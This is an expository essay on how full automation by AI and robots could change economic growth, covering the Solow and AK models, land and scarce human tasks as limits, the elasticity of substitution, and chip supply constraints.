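While land was scarce, one more worker added little to the harvest. Industrialisation reversed this. Machines accumulated along with output, the number of workers grew slowly, and labour became the input that held production back, as *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes. A standard equation for such an economy is

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Here L is labour, K is capital (machines, buildings and other produced equipment), and a is about one third. The equation is the classical one with labour in place of land. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by 2^(1/3), a rise of only 26 percent.

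Savers also have to replace capital as it wears out (depreciation). Suppose people save a quarter of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. If the capital stock is worth three years' output, replacement uses 15 percent of output and leaves 10 percent for expansion. But capital grows faster than output, so replacement takes a growing share of saving. When capital is worth five years' output, replacement takes all saving and growth stops. By then, capital has slightly more than doubled and output has risen by 29 percent.

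Robert Solow published this model in 1956, and it explains why investment alone has never made a rich country grow for long. Technology has to improve too. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) report that technology that makes labour more productive has advanced by about 2 percent a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution. Firms tend to develop this kind of technology because easing the shortage of the scarcest input is most profitable.

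### When machines can do all the work

*Full automation* is a state in which machines can do every task in production at least as cheaply as people. It could happen without a sudden breakthrough. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, robots that can replace people are possible from the start but cost too much. As equipment accumulates, another tool for the existing workers adds less to output and another worker adds more. When a is one third, building robots becomes worthwhile once a robot that does one person's work costs less than twice the value of the equipment an average worker already uses. If each worker had $200,000 of equipment, the threshold would be $400,000, ignoring running costs.

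From then on, owners can use capital as a worker or as a tool. If no other input is scarce, twice as much capital produces twice as much output. Machines eventually outnumber people so heavily that human work hardly affects the total, and the equation becomes

Y = AK

In this case A stands for the yearly output of one unit of capital, or roughly how many machines a machine can build in a year. If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction d of capital wears out each year, output grows at the rate

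g = sA − d

In this model, growth never slows down, because the millionth robot adds as much to output as the first. Edward West argued in 1815 that wealth would grow ever faster if farming had no diminishing returns, but here investment alone produces a constant growth rate. Growth speeds up only if A also rises, in which case the robots might double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next.

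Several forecasts of *explosive growth* (growth about ten times faster than today's, often defined as 30 percent a year or more) rely on this AK model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticises them for this because the simplest version of the model sets the exponent on capital to 1, which assumes away diminishing returns. Full automation gives that assumption some support, because if machines do all the work, a second factory identical to the first should produce just as much. The assumption fails if the second factory needs something nobody can make, such as a site or a mineral deposit.

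Even without a fixed factor, fast growth requires productive machines or a great deal of saving. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) simulates an economy in which AI takes over all tasks within 5 or 20 years, after which output grows steadily at 18 percent a year. In the simulation, a unit of capital produces half its own value each year and a tenth of it wears out. Growth of 18 percent therefore requires saving 56 percent of output, which the simulated households choose to do because the return is so high. If they saved a quarter, the same economy would grow by only 2.5 percent a year.

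Automation might itself raise saving, because it would shift income towards people who live on income from capital, and they save more of it than people who live on wages. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) estimates that a saving rate of 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached, would be enough for explosive growth even if machines wore out at 30 percent a year. In the AK formula, explosive growth at those rates would require machines that produce at least one and a half times their own value every year. Explosive growth therefore depends as much on whether AI systems and robots will be that productive as on whether they can replace people.

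### Adding land back

Suppose now that production also needs a fixed factor. It could be minerals or energy, but Trammell and Korinek call it land for short. Once machines have outnumbered people, output is

Y = A K^a W^(1−a)

where W is land and A is again total factor productivity. This is the equation for the classical economy, except that K now contains the workers. If A stays constant, the return on capital falls as K grows, and the economy ends in Ricardo's stationary state.

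If technology improves steadily, growth can continue for ever, and its long-run rate follows in two steps. Land does not grow, so the growth of output comes from productivity and capital:

g_Y = g_A + a g_K

In the long run, capital and output have to grow at the same rate. If capital grew faster, replacing old machines would eventually take up all saving. If output grew faster, saving would grow with it until capital caught up. Writing g for the common rate gives g = g_A + a g, or

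g = g_A / (1−a)

The division by 1−a comes from reinvestment. When productivity rises by 1 percent, output rises by 1 percent, and people save part of the gain. Capital then also grows by 1 percent, which adds another a percent to output. Saving from that extra output raises capital by a further a percent, which adds a² percent to output, and so on. The sum 1 + a + a² + … equals 1/(1−a), which is 1.5 when a is one third and 20 when a is 0.95.

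The table shows the long-run growth rate when total factor productivity grows by 1 percent a year.

| Share of income going to inputs that people cannot accumulate | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|
| 67% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 3% | 33% |

The top row resembles a present-day economy, in which labour earns most of the 67 percent. In Trammell and Korinek's example, automation raises capital's share from 33 to 95 percent and leaves 5 percent for land. Long-run growth then rises from 1.5 to 20 percent a year, even though technology improves no faster. Citing Eden and Kuruc, they say natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today. If that share were 3 percent, growth after automation would exceed the usual threshold for explosive growth.

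In the AK model, investment alone keeps output growing at a constant rate, and better technology makes growth accelerate. Once land is added, growth from investment alone eventually fades to zero, and steady technical progress gives steady growth. Trammell and Korinek call this difference a technicality if land's share of income is small enough. Doubling the capital stock cuts the return on capital by 37 percent when scarce inputs earn 67 percent of income, but by only 3.4 percent when they earn 5 percent.

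The formula takes g_A as given, so it does not predict whether technology will keep improving. If productivity stopped growing, every entry in the table would be zero. The formula also assumes that land earns the same share of income however scarce it becomes, which is true only if the elasticity of substitution is exactly one.

### Hanson's estimate and the price of computers

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), calculated how much growth might speed up if computers became able to do people's jobs. His production function has three inputs:

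Y = A L^0.25 K^0.5 M^0.02

M is ordinary computers that help people work, K is all other capital, including education, and L is labour, which at first only people supply. When computers become cheap enough, owners also build machines that can do the same work, and L becomes the sum of human and machine labour.

The exponents add up to 0.77 rather than 1, and the missing 0.23 acts as a fixed factor. Hanson described it as diminishing returns to all inputs together, and included it to stop growth from accelerating without limit. An earlier version of Trammell and Korinek's survey (2020) restated the model with land as the missing input, which has the same effect on growth.

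Hanson assumed that technology in general improves by 1 percent a year, population grows by 1.5 percent, and the price of computers halves every two years. A price that halves in two years falls at a continuous rate of 34.7 percent a year. Before machines can replace people, growth in percent per year is

(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3

Output then doubles every 16 years. When machines supply nearly all labour, population growth no longer matters, and the weight on computers rises from 0.02 to 0.27:

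(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45

Output now doubles every 18 months. Because labour can be accumulated, the denominator falls from 0.48 to 0.23, which roughly doubles the growth rate. The numerator grows about fivefold because the price of computers now affects the price of all labour, so the same amount of saving buys many more workers each year. This acts like an increase in the rate of technical progress from the 1 percent a year in the land formula to 10.4 percent.

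Changing only the price trend shows how much depends on it.

| Time for computer prices to halve | Growth before machines replace people | Growth after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.3% | 45% |
| 2.5 years | 4.0% | 37% |
| 4 years | 3.6% | 25% |
| 10 years | 3.2% | 12% |
| Prices stay constant | 2.9% | 4.3% |

Hanson's result and Trammell and Korinek's are both often summed up as tenfold faster growth, but they have different causes. Trammell and Korinek assume slow technical progress and a very small share of income for land. Hanson leaves a much larger share for scarce inputs and relies on computers getting cheaper. If they never did, machine labour in his model would raise growth by about half instead of multiplying it by ten.

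Hanson's price trend was realistic for computer hardware, where prices halve about every 2.5 years according to *Explosive growth from AI automation*. The trend is less realistic for robots, whose motors, joints and metal frames have not become cheaper nearly as fast. If physical work needs robot bodies that stay expensive, falling chip prices lower only part of the cost of a machine worker. The extra growth would then be smaller, and it would shrink further as the body became most of the cost.

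Falling prices also discourage investment. A machine bought today will compete next year with machines that cost 29 percent less. If savers want a return of 5 percent, the machine has to earn about a third of its price in the first year. Hanson's formula includes this effect and still gives growth of 45 percent.

Two simplifications raise the estimate. In the model, nothing wears out, and firms can produce and install any amount of equipment instantly, whereas real factories and power stations take years to build. Hanson still considered his estimate conservative, mainly because technology in the model improves at the same pace however fast the economy grows, but also because he assumed strong diminishing returns to all inputs together. If the three exponents are a fifth higher, with general progress slowed to keep growth before automation the same, output doubles in less than six months.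 If people keep some jobs to themselves and these have an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience, again choosing the numbers so that output doubles every 16 years before automation. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 then cut the doubling time to 13 months. At 0.24 the model had no steady growth rate, and growth accelerated without end. A model this sensitive to a change of 0.001 can't give a reliable forecast, but the result suggests that the assumption about progress matters more than the precise size of the exponents.

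Hanson argued that such growth was not too strange to take seriously. He pointed to his earlier extrapolation from long-run economic history, which gave a median date of about 2025 for the start of an era in which the world economy doubles every year or two. That date has passed without the acceleration, although Hanson had stressed how uncertain it was.

### How easily other inputs can replace land

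If machines can be only a poor replacement for land, the growth formula no longer holds. A more general production function allows any elasticity of substitution σ. With today's output, land and accumulable inputs all set equal to 1, it is

Y = [a X^(−q) + (1−a) W^(−q)]^(−1/q), where q = (1−σ)/σ

X stands for everything that people can accumulate, now including labour, and 1−a is land's share of income today. The equation looks forbidding, but it is simple when σ is 0.5. Then q equals 1, and with a land share of 5 percent and no change in the amount of land,

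Y = 1 / (0.95/X + 0.05)

As X grows, 0.95/X shrinks towards zero and output approaches 1/0.05, or 20. A million times as many machines could not raise output more than 20-fold. The same step works for every elasticity below one. The term with X disappears, and the highest possible output, as a multiple of today's, is

(1−a)^(−σ/(1−σ))

For a land share of 5 percent, the ceiling is 20 raised to the power σ/(1−σ). This is about 2.7 if σ is 0.25 (a power of one third) and 160,000 if σ is 0.8 (a power of 4). If σ is above one, q is negative, so the term with X grows instead of shrinking and there is no ceiling. There is also no ceiling if σ is exactly one, where the equation turns back into the one with constant shares.

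The table shows output at different elasticities as a multiple of its starting level. The amount of land and the technology stay constant.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the other inputs | Output with 100 times the other inputs | Output when the return on investment has halved | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 17 | 6.6 | 20 |
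| 0.8 | 8.6 | 66 | 140 | 160,000 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 79 | 520,000 | none |
| 1.5 | 9.2 | 89 | it never halves | none |

A ceiling on output can overstate how far an economy would grow, because people stop investing well before output reaches it. If the return on investment starts at twice the lowest rate savers will accept, accumulation ends when the return has halved. With an elasticity of 0.8, output has by then risen 140-fold, which is less than a thousandth of the way to the ceiling. With an elasticity of one, it could rise 520,000-fold. With an elasticity of 1.5, the return never falls below 90 percent of its starting level, so investment can drive growth for ever, much as in the AK model.

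Whether the elasticity is 0.8 or 1.5 makes little difference over the first tenfold increase in other inputs, so an economy could grow for decades without anyone finding out which is closer to the truth. Only an elasticity of 0.5 or less would become obvious early.

New technology can raise the ceiling by making land more productive. If each unit of land could support 2 percent more production every year, the ceiling would rise by 2 percent a year, and output could grow no faster than that once land was the binding constraint. Land's share of income would approach 100 percent, and the multiplier 1/(1−a) would fall from 20 towards 1. With an elasticity below one, land does not stay cheap, so growth of 20 percent is no longer possible.

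*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) finds the same threshold from a different starting point. It divides inputs into information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly, and everything else. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below one, growth eventually slows to the pace of the inputs that improve least, whereas above one, information capital comes to dominate production and growth accelerates. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that became 10 percent more productive every year, the acceleration appeared only after about 70 years.

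Nordhaus thought that scarce materials need not prevent this, because the resources needed for a given output can fall very far. By his estimate, a computation now needs about a ten-trillionth of the energy it needed on ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. That is an extreme case, and nobody has found a way to make comparable reductions in the steel needed for a bridge or the land needed for a wheat crop.

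### What is known about the elasticity

Economists have measured how well capital replaces labour far more often than how well other inputs replace land. Nordhaus concluded from earlier studies and American data that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is close to one, but that the evidence is not enough to tell whether it is above or below one. The elasticity between land and other inputs need not be the same.

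The estimates for land itself disagree. Wilde (2012), in *How substitutable are fixed factors in production?*, used plague outbreaks in pre-industrial England to separate the effect of scarce labour from other changes, since an epidemic changed the number of workers but not the amount of land. Wilde estimated an elasticity significantly below one, and also found that denser populations, which had less land per person, developed more land-saving technology.

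For modern buildings, the elasticity seems to be above one. *Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation* (2023) collects estimates of 1.16 for housing and 1.39 for commercial property in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and about 1.25 for Chicago and Berlin. These estimates are consistent with Wilde's if how easily other inputs can replace land depends on what the land is used for. A developer can add floors when land is expensive, whereas a medieval farmer could weed and manure a field more carefully but could not add growing area above it.

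Eden and Kuruc's elasticity of about one for natural resources in the world economy may hold only when inventors have time to respond to a shortage. An economy growing by 20 percent a year would achieve a century's growth at today's rate in about 15 years, so a lower short-run elasticity might matter more.

Economists who assume an elasticity of substitution of one rarely base the choice on evidence. Wilde observed that few estimates existed and most models used one because it was convenient. Trammell and Korinek chose it as a middle course. They consider a hard ceiling unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, because so little of total income goes to resources, but they think it too optimistic to assume that resources will not slow growth at all.

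An elasticity of one is a reasonable guess for an economy not much larger than today's, but the elasticity might fall as the economy grew and people used up the easy substitutes. Every product needs some minimum of matter and energy.

### The first decades after automation

Even if the elasticity is one and stays there, an automated economy would not start growing by 20 percent a year at once. The rate g_A/(1−a) describes a path that the economy approaches over time. Capital grows at the rate

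g_K = s(Y/K) − d

so its growth depends on how much output each unit of capital produces. If this amount is low at first, capital grows slowly. Technical progress then raises output faster than capital accumulates, Y/K increases, and growth speeds up. The growth rate of Y/K is

g_A − (1−a) g_K = (1−a)(g − g_K)

where g is the long-run rate. A small land share makes 1−a small, so Y/K hardly changes from one year to the next. Close to the long-run path, the remaining gap shrinks each year by a fraction of about

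(1−a)(g + d)

Land's small share of income makes long-run growth fast, but it also makes the economy slow to reach that growth. With land's share at 5 percent, long-run growth at 20 percent and depreciation at 5 percent, the gap would close at 0.05 × 0.25, or 1.25 percent a year, so closing half of it would take 55 years. In the economy before automation, where scarce inputs earn two thirds of income, the same formula gives about 4.3 percent a year, and half the gap closes in 16 years.

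The next table shows output growth after full automation, with productivity growth of 1 percent a year, a land share of 5 percent, a saving rate of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent. For simplicity, it leaves out human labour from the start.

| Yearly output per unit of capital at the start | At the start | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
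| One third | 4.2% | 5.5% | 7.7% | 11% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 44% | 35% | 29% | 24% | 20% |

In the top row, capital is as productive as in an economy whose capital stock is worth three years' output. Growth starts at 4.2 percent and is still below 8 percent after 50 years. In the bottom row, machines produce twice their own value every year, and growth starts far above its long-run rate. The long-run rate is the same in all three rows, so it is almost no guide to the growth that people alive at the time of automation would see.

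Land hardly affects growth at the start either. Without any fixed factor, growth in the top row would start at 4.3 percent instead of 4.2. Growth in the first decades depends on how quickly machines can produce more machines and how much of their output people reinvest. The nearest precedent that *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites is China's catch-up with richer countries, when its economy grew about 10 percent a year for long periods and about 15 percent at its fastest. The comparison is only a rough guide, because China could copy existing technology and move workers out of farming, while an automated economy could build its workers.

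Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, separate the two horizons in a similar way. They expect AI to become far more capable, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. The top row of the table gives similar figures for the first 15 years, under the assumption that machines can already do everything.

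A slow start also makes the long-run rate harder to believe. In the top row, output is about 19 times its starting level after 50 years and more than 2,000 times after a century, yet growth has reached only 11 percent. Growth would get close to 20 percent only if land's share of income stayed at 5 percent while the economy became many thousands of times larger. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.8, land's share would be far higher by then and people would have stopped investing long before, unless new technology had greatly reduced the amount of land needed.

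## Could work that only people can do take the place of land?

Human labour could hold back an automated economy as land held back the classical one, but only while some essential tasks still need people. Growth models that assume full automation leave out the period, perhaps a long one, when machines can do most jobs but not all, and human labour remains the fixed factor.

### Output as a list of tasks

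In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe production as a long list of tasks. At first people do all of them, but a machine can take over a task once someone finds a way to automate it. The tasks are gross complements, meaning that plenty of one doesn't make up for too little of another. For example, a hospital with unlimited X-ray images still needs someone to set broken bones.

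How much the remaining tasks limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If it is 0.5, output behaves like average speed on a journey with legs of equal length. If a walker could cover half the route instantly, the other half would still take as long as before, so the average speed would only double.

Let b be the share of tasks that machines do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers, where one machine does as much as one worker. If machines and workers each spread evenly over their own tasks, output is

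Y = 1 / (b²/K + (1−b)²/L)

With no automation, b is zero and output per worker is 1. With unlimited machines, the term containing K vanishes and output per worker reaches its cap:

1 / (1−b)²

If machines do half the tasks, output can rise to at most four times its starting level. It doubles because those tasks no longer limit it, then doubles again because the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets twice as much labour.

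The table shows output per worker as a multiple of its level without automation.

| Share of tasks that machines do | 100 machines per worker | 10,000 machines per worker | Unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 55 | 99 | 100 |
| 99% | 101 | 5,050 | 10,000 |

In the top row, increasing the number of machines per worker from 100 to 10,000 adds almost nothing. These are Ricardo's diminishing returns, with tasks that only people can do in place of land. The last tasks to be automated matter most. Automating the first half of the list raises the cap fourfold, but going from 90 to 99 percent raises it a hundredfold, and automating the final 1 percent removes it.

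Output can still grow fast before it reaches a cap. At 30 percent a year, it would take about 18 years to rise a hundredfold. An economy that quickly automated 90 percent of its tasks could therefore have more than a decade of explosive growth before the limited supply of human labour stopped it, if it could build machines fast enough.

For other elasticities σ, the cap is (1−b)^(−1/(1−σ)). With 90 percent of tasks automated (b = 0.9), the cap is 27 if the elasticity is 0.3 and 100,000 if it is 0.8. As with land, there is no cap if the elasticity is one or more.

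### Baumol's cost disease

William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow ones expand. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*. Suppose a shirtmaker makes ten shirts a day, a barber gives ten haircuts, and both earn the same, so a shirt costs as much as a haircut. If new machines let the shirtmaker make a hundred shirts a day, barbers' pay has to keep up or they will leave for the factory, so a haircut now costs as much as ten shirts. If people still buy equal numbers of each, haircuts rise from half of their spending to 91 percent.

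Further progress in shirtmaking then adds little to output. The first tenfold improvement lets the same workforce produce 82 percent more shirts and haircuts, and a second adds only 9 percent. Aghion and colleagues apply this reasoning to computing, where calculations have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated.

The cost disease also helps explain how two centuries of automation could leave growth fairly steady. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year raises the cap by about 2 percent a year. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, output grows steadily and workers keep about two thirds of income, even as the share of tasks they do shrinks towards zero. This happens because the few tasks left to them are scarce and expensive relative to abundant machine work. But if automation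 is fast enough relative to investment, nearly all income goes to the owners of machines.

### Weak links in the American economy

Economists call a scarce, essential task a *weak link*, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure how much weak links have held back growth in the United States. They lacked data on the share of tasks machines did at each date, so they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

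Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Nordhaus had judged the elasticity between capital and labour to be close to one, but the more recent estimates they cite range from 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because firms can also replace labour by automating whole tasks.

Their calculations suggest that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had kept improving their machines but had automated no new tasks after 1950, productivity would have grown at least 87 percent less since then. These results rely heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If firms really automated tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

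Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if AI could do some kinds of work in unlimited amounts. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, so with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by only about 2 percent. If all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, became unlimited, output would rise by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3. That figure leaves out any gain from moving displaced workers into the remaining jobs. If those workers make up half the workforce and do these jobs as well as existing workers, the gain is about 48 percent.

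For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which firms keep automating new tasks, including some in research. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Output then becomes infinite before 2060. No real economy could do this, but the model includes no land or energy to limit output.

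The explosion does not happen if people must always do 3 percent of the tasks. Growth then eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the slower scenario, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether or not people must always do some of the work, so growth statistics would give little help in telling which kind of economy we live in.

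The growth forecasts are still changing. In the May 2026 slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones shows growth reaching 13 percent in the faster scenario. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) dates this to 2040 and reports that the newer version uses an elasticity of 0.2. Bayesian Investor still considers the forecast too low and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by then. The main objection is that Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from automation before AI could learn many kinds of work, using data that end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match a typical worker by about 2030, after which the weak links would mostly be things like energy.

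Both sides accept that a few human tasks could hold back everything else, but they disagree about how soon machines will do those tasks. A historical average is a weak guide to the timing if AI can learn many tasks at once. Growth could also lag well behind the technology until factories have built enough robots.

Radiology shows how weak links can protect a job. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. As Jones notes, there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and cheaper scan reading can make the rest more valuable. Someone whose whole job is driving has no such protection from self-driving cars.

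### Will people spend more on computation as it gets cheaper?

Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Its users are not 100 million times more productive. The effect of a cheaper input on the whole economy depends partly on its *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage increase in purchases when its price falls by 1 percent.

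Suppose computation becomes a hundred times cheaper. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, people buy ten times as much and spend a tenth as much. If it is 1, they buy a hundred times as much and spend the same. If it is 1.5, they buy a thousand times as much and spend ten times as much. The Jevons paradox, in which more efficient engines increase coal use, likewise occurs only if demand for steam power is elastic enough.

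Spending matters because an input's share of income determines how much it can add to growth. If 3 percent of income goes to computers, a 40 percent annual increase in computing power adds only about one percentage point to annual growth. Computing could add much more only if its share of income rose.

That share has not risen in recent decades. Jones and Tonetti report that information technology's share of income in American private business was about 3.7 percent before the dot-com boom, 4.3 percent at the boom's height around 2000, and is 3.0 percent now. The economist John Quiggin infers from the longer record that the elasticity is close to one, because spending on information technology has stayed a roughly constant share of the economy. The fall since 2000 fits an elasticity somewhat below one, as the weak-links model predicts.

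It is not yet clear whether AI will break this pattern. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (November 2026) wrote that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for, was growing fast as their price collapsed, but he cited a chart by Paul Kedrosky showing that spending on them had levelled off. Although he said nobody could be sure, he therefore thought it slightly more likely that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected. In that case, investors would lose most of the money they have put into data centres.

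A plateau in spending on computation is weak evidence about the long run, because it mostly reflects work that AI can already do. When AI becomes able to do a new job, employers could spend the wages they used to pay for it on computation. In the task model, computation's share of income falls as computation gets cheaper on tasks that are already automated, and rises with each newly automated task. The first effect has been stronger since 2000, but the second would be stronger if machines became able to do nearly everything.

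### Work that growth does not need

A task that only people can do limits growth only if the rest of the economy needs more and more of it. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure, from *supplementary* work, such as hospitality or the arts. Bottleneck work has to expand as the economy grows, or the value of an extra hour of it rises without limit. The economy can grow for ever with a fixed amount of supplementary work, and the price of that work stays within bounds.

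Restrepo considers an economy in which computers, controlling robots where necessary, can do every kind of work if they have enough *compute*, the computing capacity available to train and run AI systems. Compute is limited at any time but keeps growing. Restrepo proves that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. If people alone did even one kind of bottleneck work, the rest of the economy would outgrow it, and automating that work would eventually be worth almost any amount of compute. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, output grows as fast as compute, and workers' share of income falls towards zero.

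Some services seem to need a human because customers want one. Restrepo doubts that this preference is always as strong as it looks. A patient might prefer a human therapist to an average AI system, but perhaps not to one that matched the world's best therapists and was available at any hour. Parents would be unlikely to refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because a machine had made it. The argument is weaker for live music or sport, where audiences come to see what people can do, and Restrepo accepts that such work might remain human.

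These services can take a large share of spending without slowing the production of anything else, because making a robot or a power station does not require a concert. They can still slow *measured* growth, because statisticians weight the growth of each product by its share of spending. Suppose machine-made output grows by 20 percent a year and human services do not grow at all. If human services take 10 percent of spending, measured growth is 18 percent. It falls to 10 percent if their share is 50 percent, and to 2 percent if their share is 90 percent. Machine-made output grows just as fast in all three cases, so slow measured growth would partly reflect how much people value services provided by other people.

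A legal requirement for human work could limit growth more than a preference for being served by people. If a licensed engineer had to inspect every new power station in person, the supply of engineers would limit the supply of electricity, and therefore everything that machines do. This limit would hold even if machines could do the inspections, at least until lawmakers changed the rule.

### If physical work resists automation

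Restrepo's result assumes that a finite amount of compute can do every kind of work. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, questions this for physical tasks. Moravec's paradox is that skills people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, are often hard for machines, while machines find arithmetic and chess easy. Bara shows that if some essential physical task always required people, workers would keep a positive share of income however much compute there was.

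In Bara's main example, cognitive and physical work each earn half of income, and the elasticity of substitution between them is one. The need for people to do physical work then slows growth but does not stop it. If compute grows by 20 percent a year while the number of workers and their productivity stay constant, output grows by 10 percent. With an elasticity below one, the fixed supply of physical work would eventually stop growth.

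Bara offers no evidence that any physical task is impossible to automate. In a numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of cognitive work, and compute grows by about 22 percent a year. Machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. These dates are not forecasts, since the imaginary economy has only about 500,000 workers and the compute needed for each task never falls. The example mainly shows how much the timing depends on how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every year, the gap between the two dates would shrink from about 80 years to 23.

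### How human work differs from land

Wheat cannot grow without soil, but most tasks need people only because nobody has built a machine that does them well enough. Even if the number of people is fixed, the share of tasks that need them may keep shrinking. Coal reduced the need for land in a similar way, but it could not replace the fields that grew food. Automation could, in principle, replace workers in every task except those that customers or the law reserve for people. Jones expects the large gains to arrive only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so human work could delay fast growth for decades without ruling it out.

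Full automation would not remove every weak link, because machines can take over some tasks without making them much more productive. Aghion and colleagues give the example of power stations, whose efficiency has risen only modestly and is limited by the laws of thermodynamics. Building more power stations could make up for this, as long as the economy had the materials, fuel and space for them.

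## Are chips and electricity lasting limits or temporary shortages?

Chips and electricity are in short supply in late 2026, but unlike land, people can make more of both. A chip shortage lasts about as long as it takes to build new factories, usually two to four years, and in the meantime it limits AI much as a fixed factor would. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies worry less about its price than about how soon they can get it.

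### Telling a shortage from a fixed factor

Owners of a scarce input may be earning a Ricardian rent, as landlords did, or only a quasi-rent, as the makers of Ricardo's fashionable cloth did. To tell which, we can ask whether a higher price leads to more supply, how soon, and whether the extra supply costs more to produce than the existing supply.

High profits can last for many years without being Ricardian rent. If chipmakers double production every year and buyers also want twice as much at the old price, the shortage never ends, even though supply grows 32-fold in five years. A landlord facing the same growth in demand would collect more and more rent on the same number of acres. The quantity produced is therefore better evidence of whether supply is fixed than how long high profits have lasted.

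### How companies make an AI chip

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others design AI chips, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures nearly all of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet light to etch circuits onto silicon wafers, with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. It then cuts the wafers into *logic dies*, the parts that calculate. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the dies fast enough to keep them busy. TSMC joins dies and memory into a finished chip in a step called advanced packaging.

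Extra memory cannot replace a missing logic die, so these inputs are gross complements and the scarcest one limits production. The scarcest input keeps changing. In 2023 it was packaging, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity roughly fivefold in two years, from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Packaging is still sometimes scarce, and a shortage reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million. But packaging is unlike land because manufacturers can expand its supply quickly.

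The supply of logic dies takes longer to expand. A new fabrication plant, or fab, takes two to four years to build and sometimes more, largely because its clean rooms have to be almost free of dust. TSMC ran its 3-nanometre production lines at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 it has run them at around 100 percent or above, partly by putting off maintenance. By spring 2026 customers had booked all of its capacity for the next generation of chips through 2028, including the whole of a planned Arizona fab that was not yet under construction. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027.

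Until recently, AI companies could get more logic dies by outbidding other industries, much as farmers can grow more wheat by converting pasture. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Phones and computers used most of the rest. AI companies had less room to expand than the 12 percent figure suggests, because it covers several generations of chip technology, while Nvidia and Google compete for the same 3-nanometre lines to make their newest AI chips.

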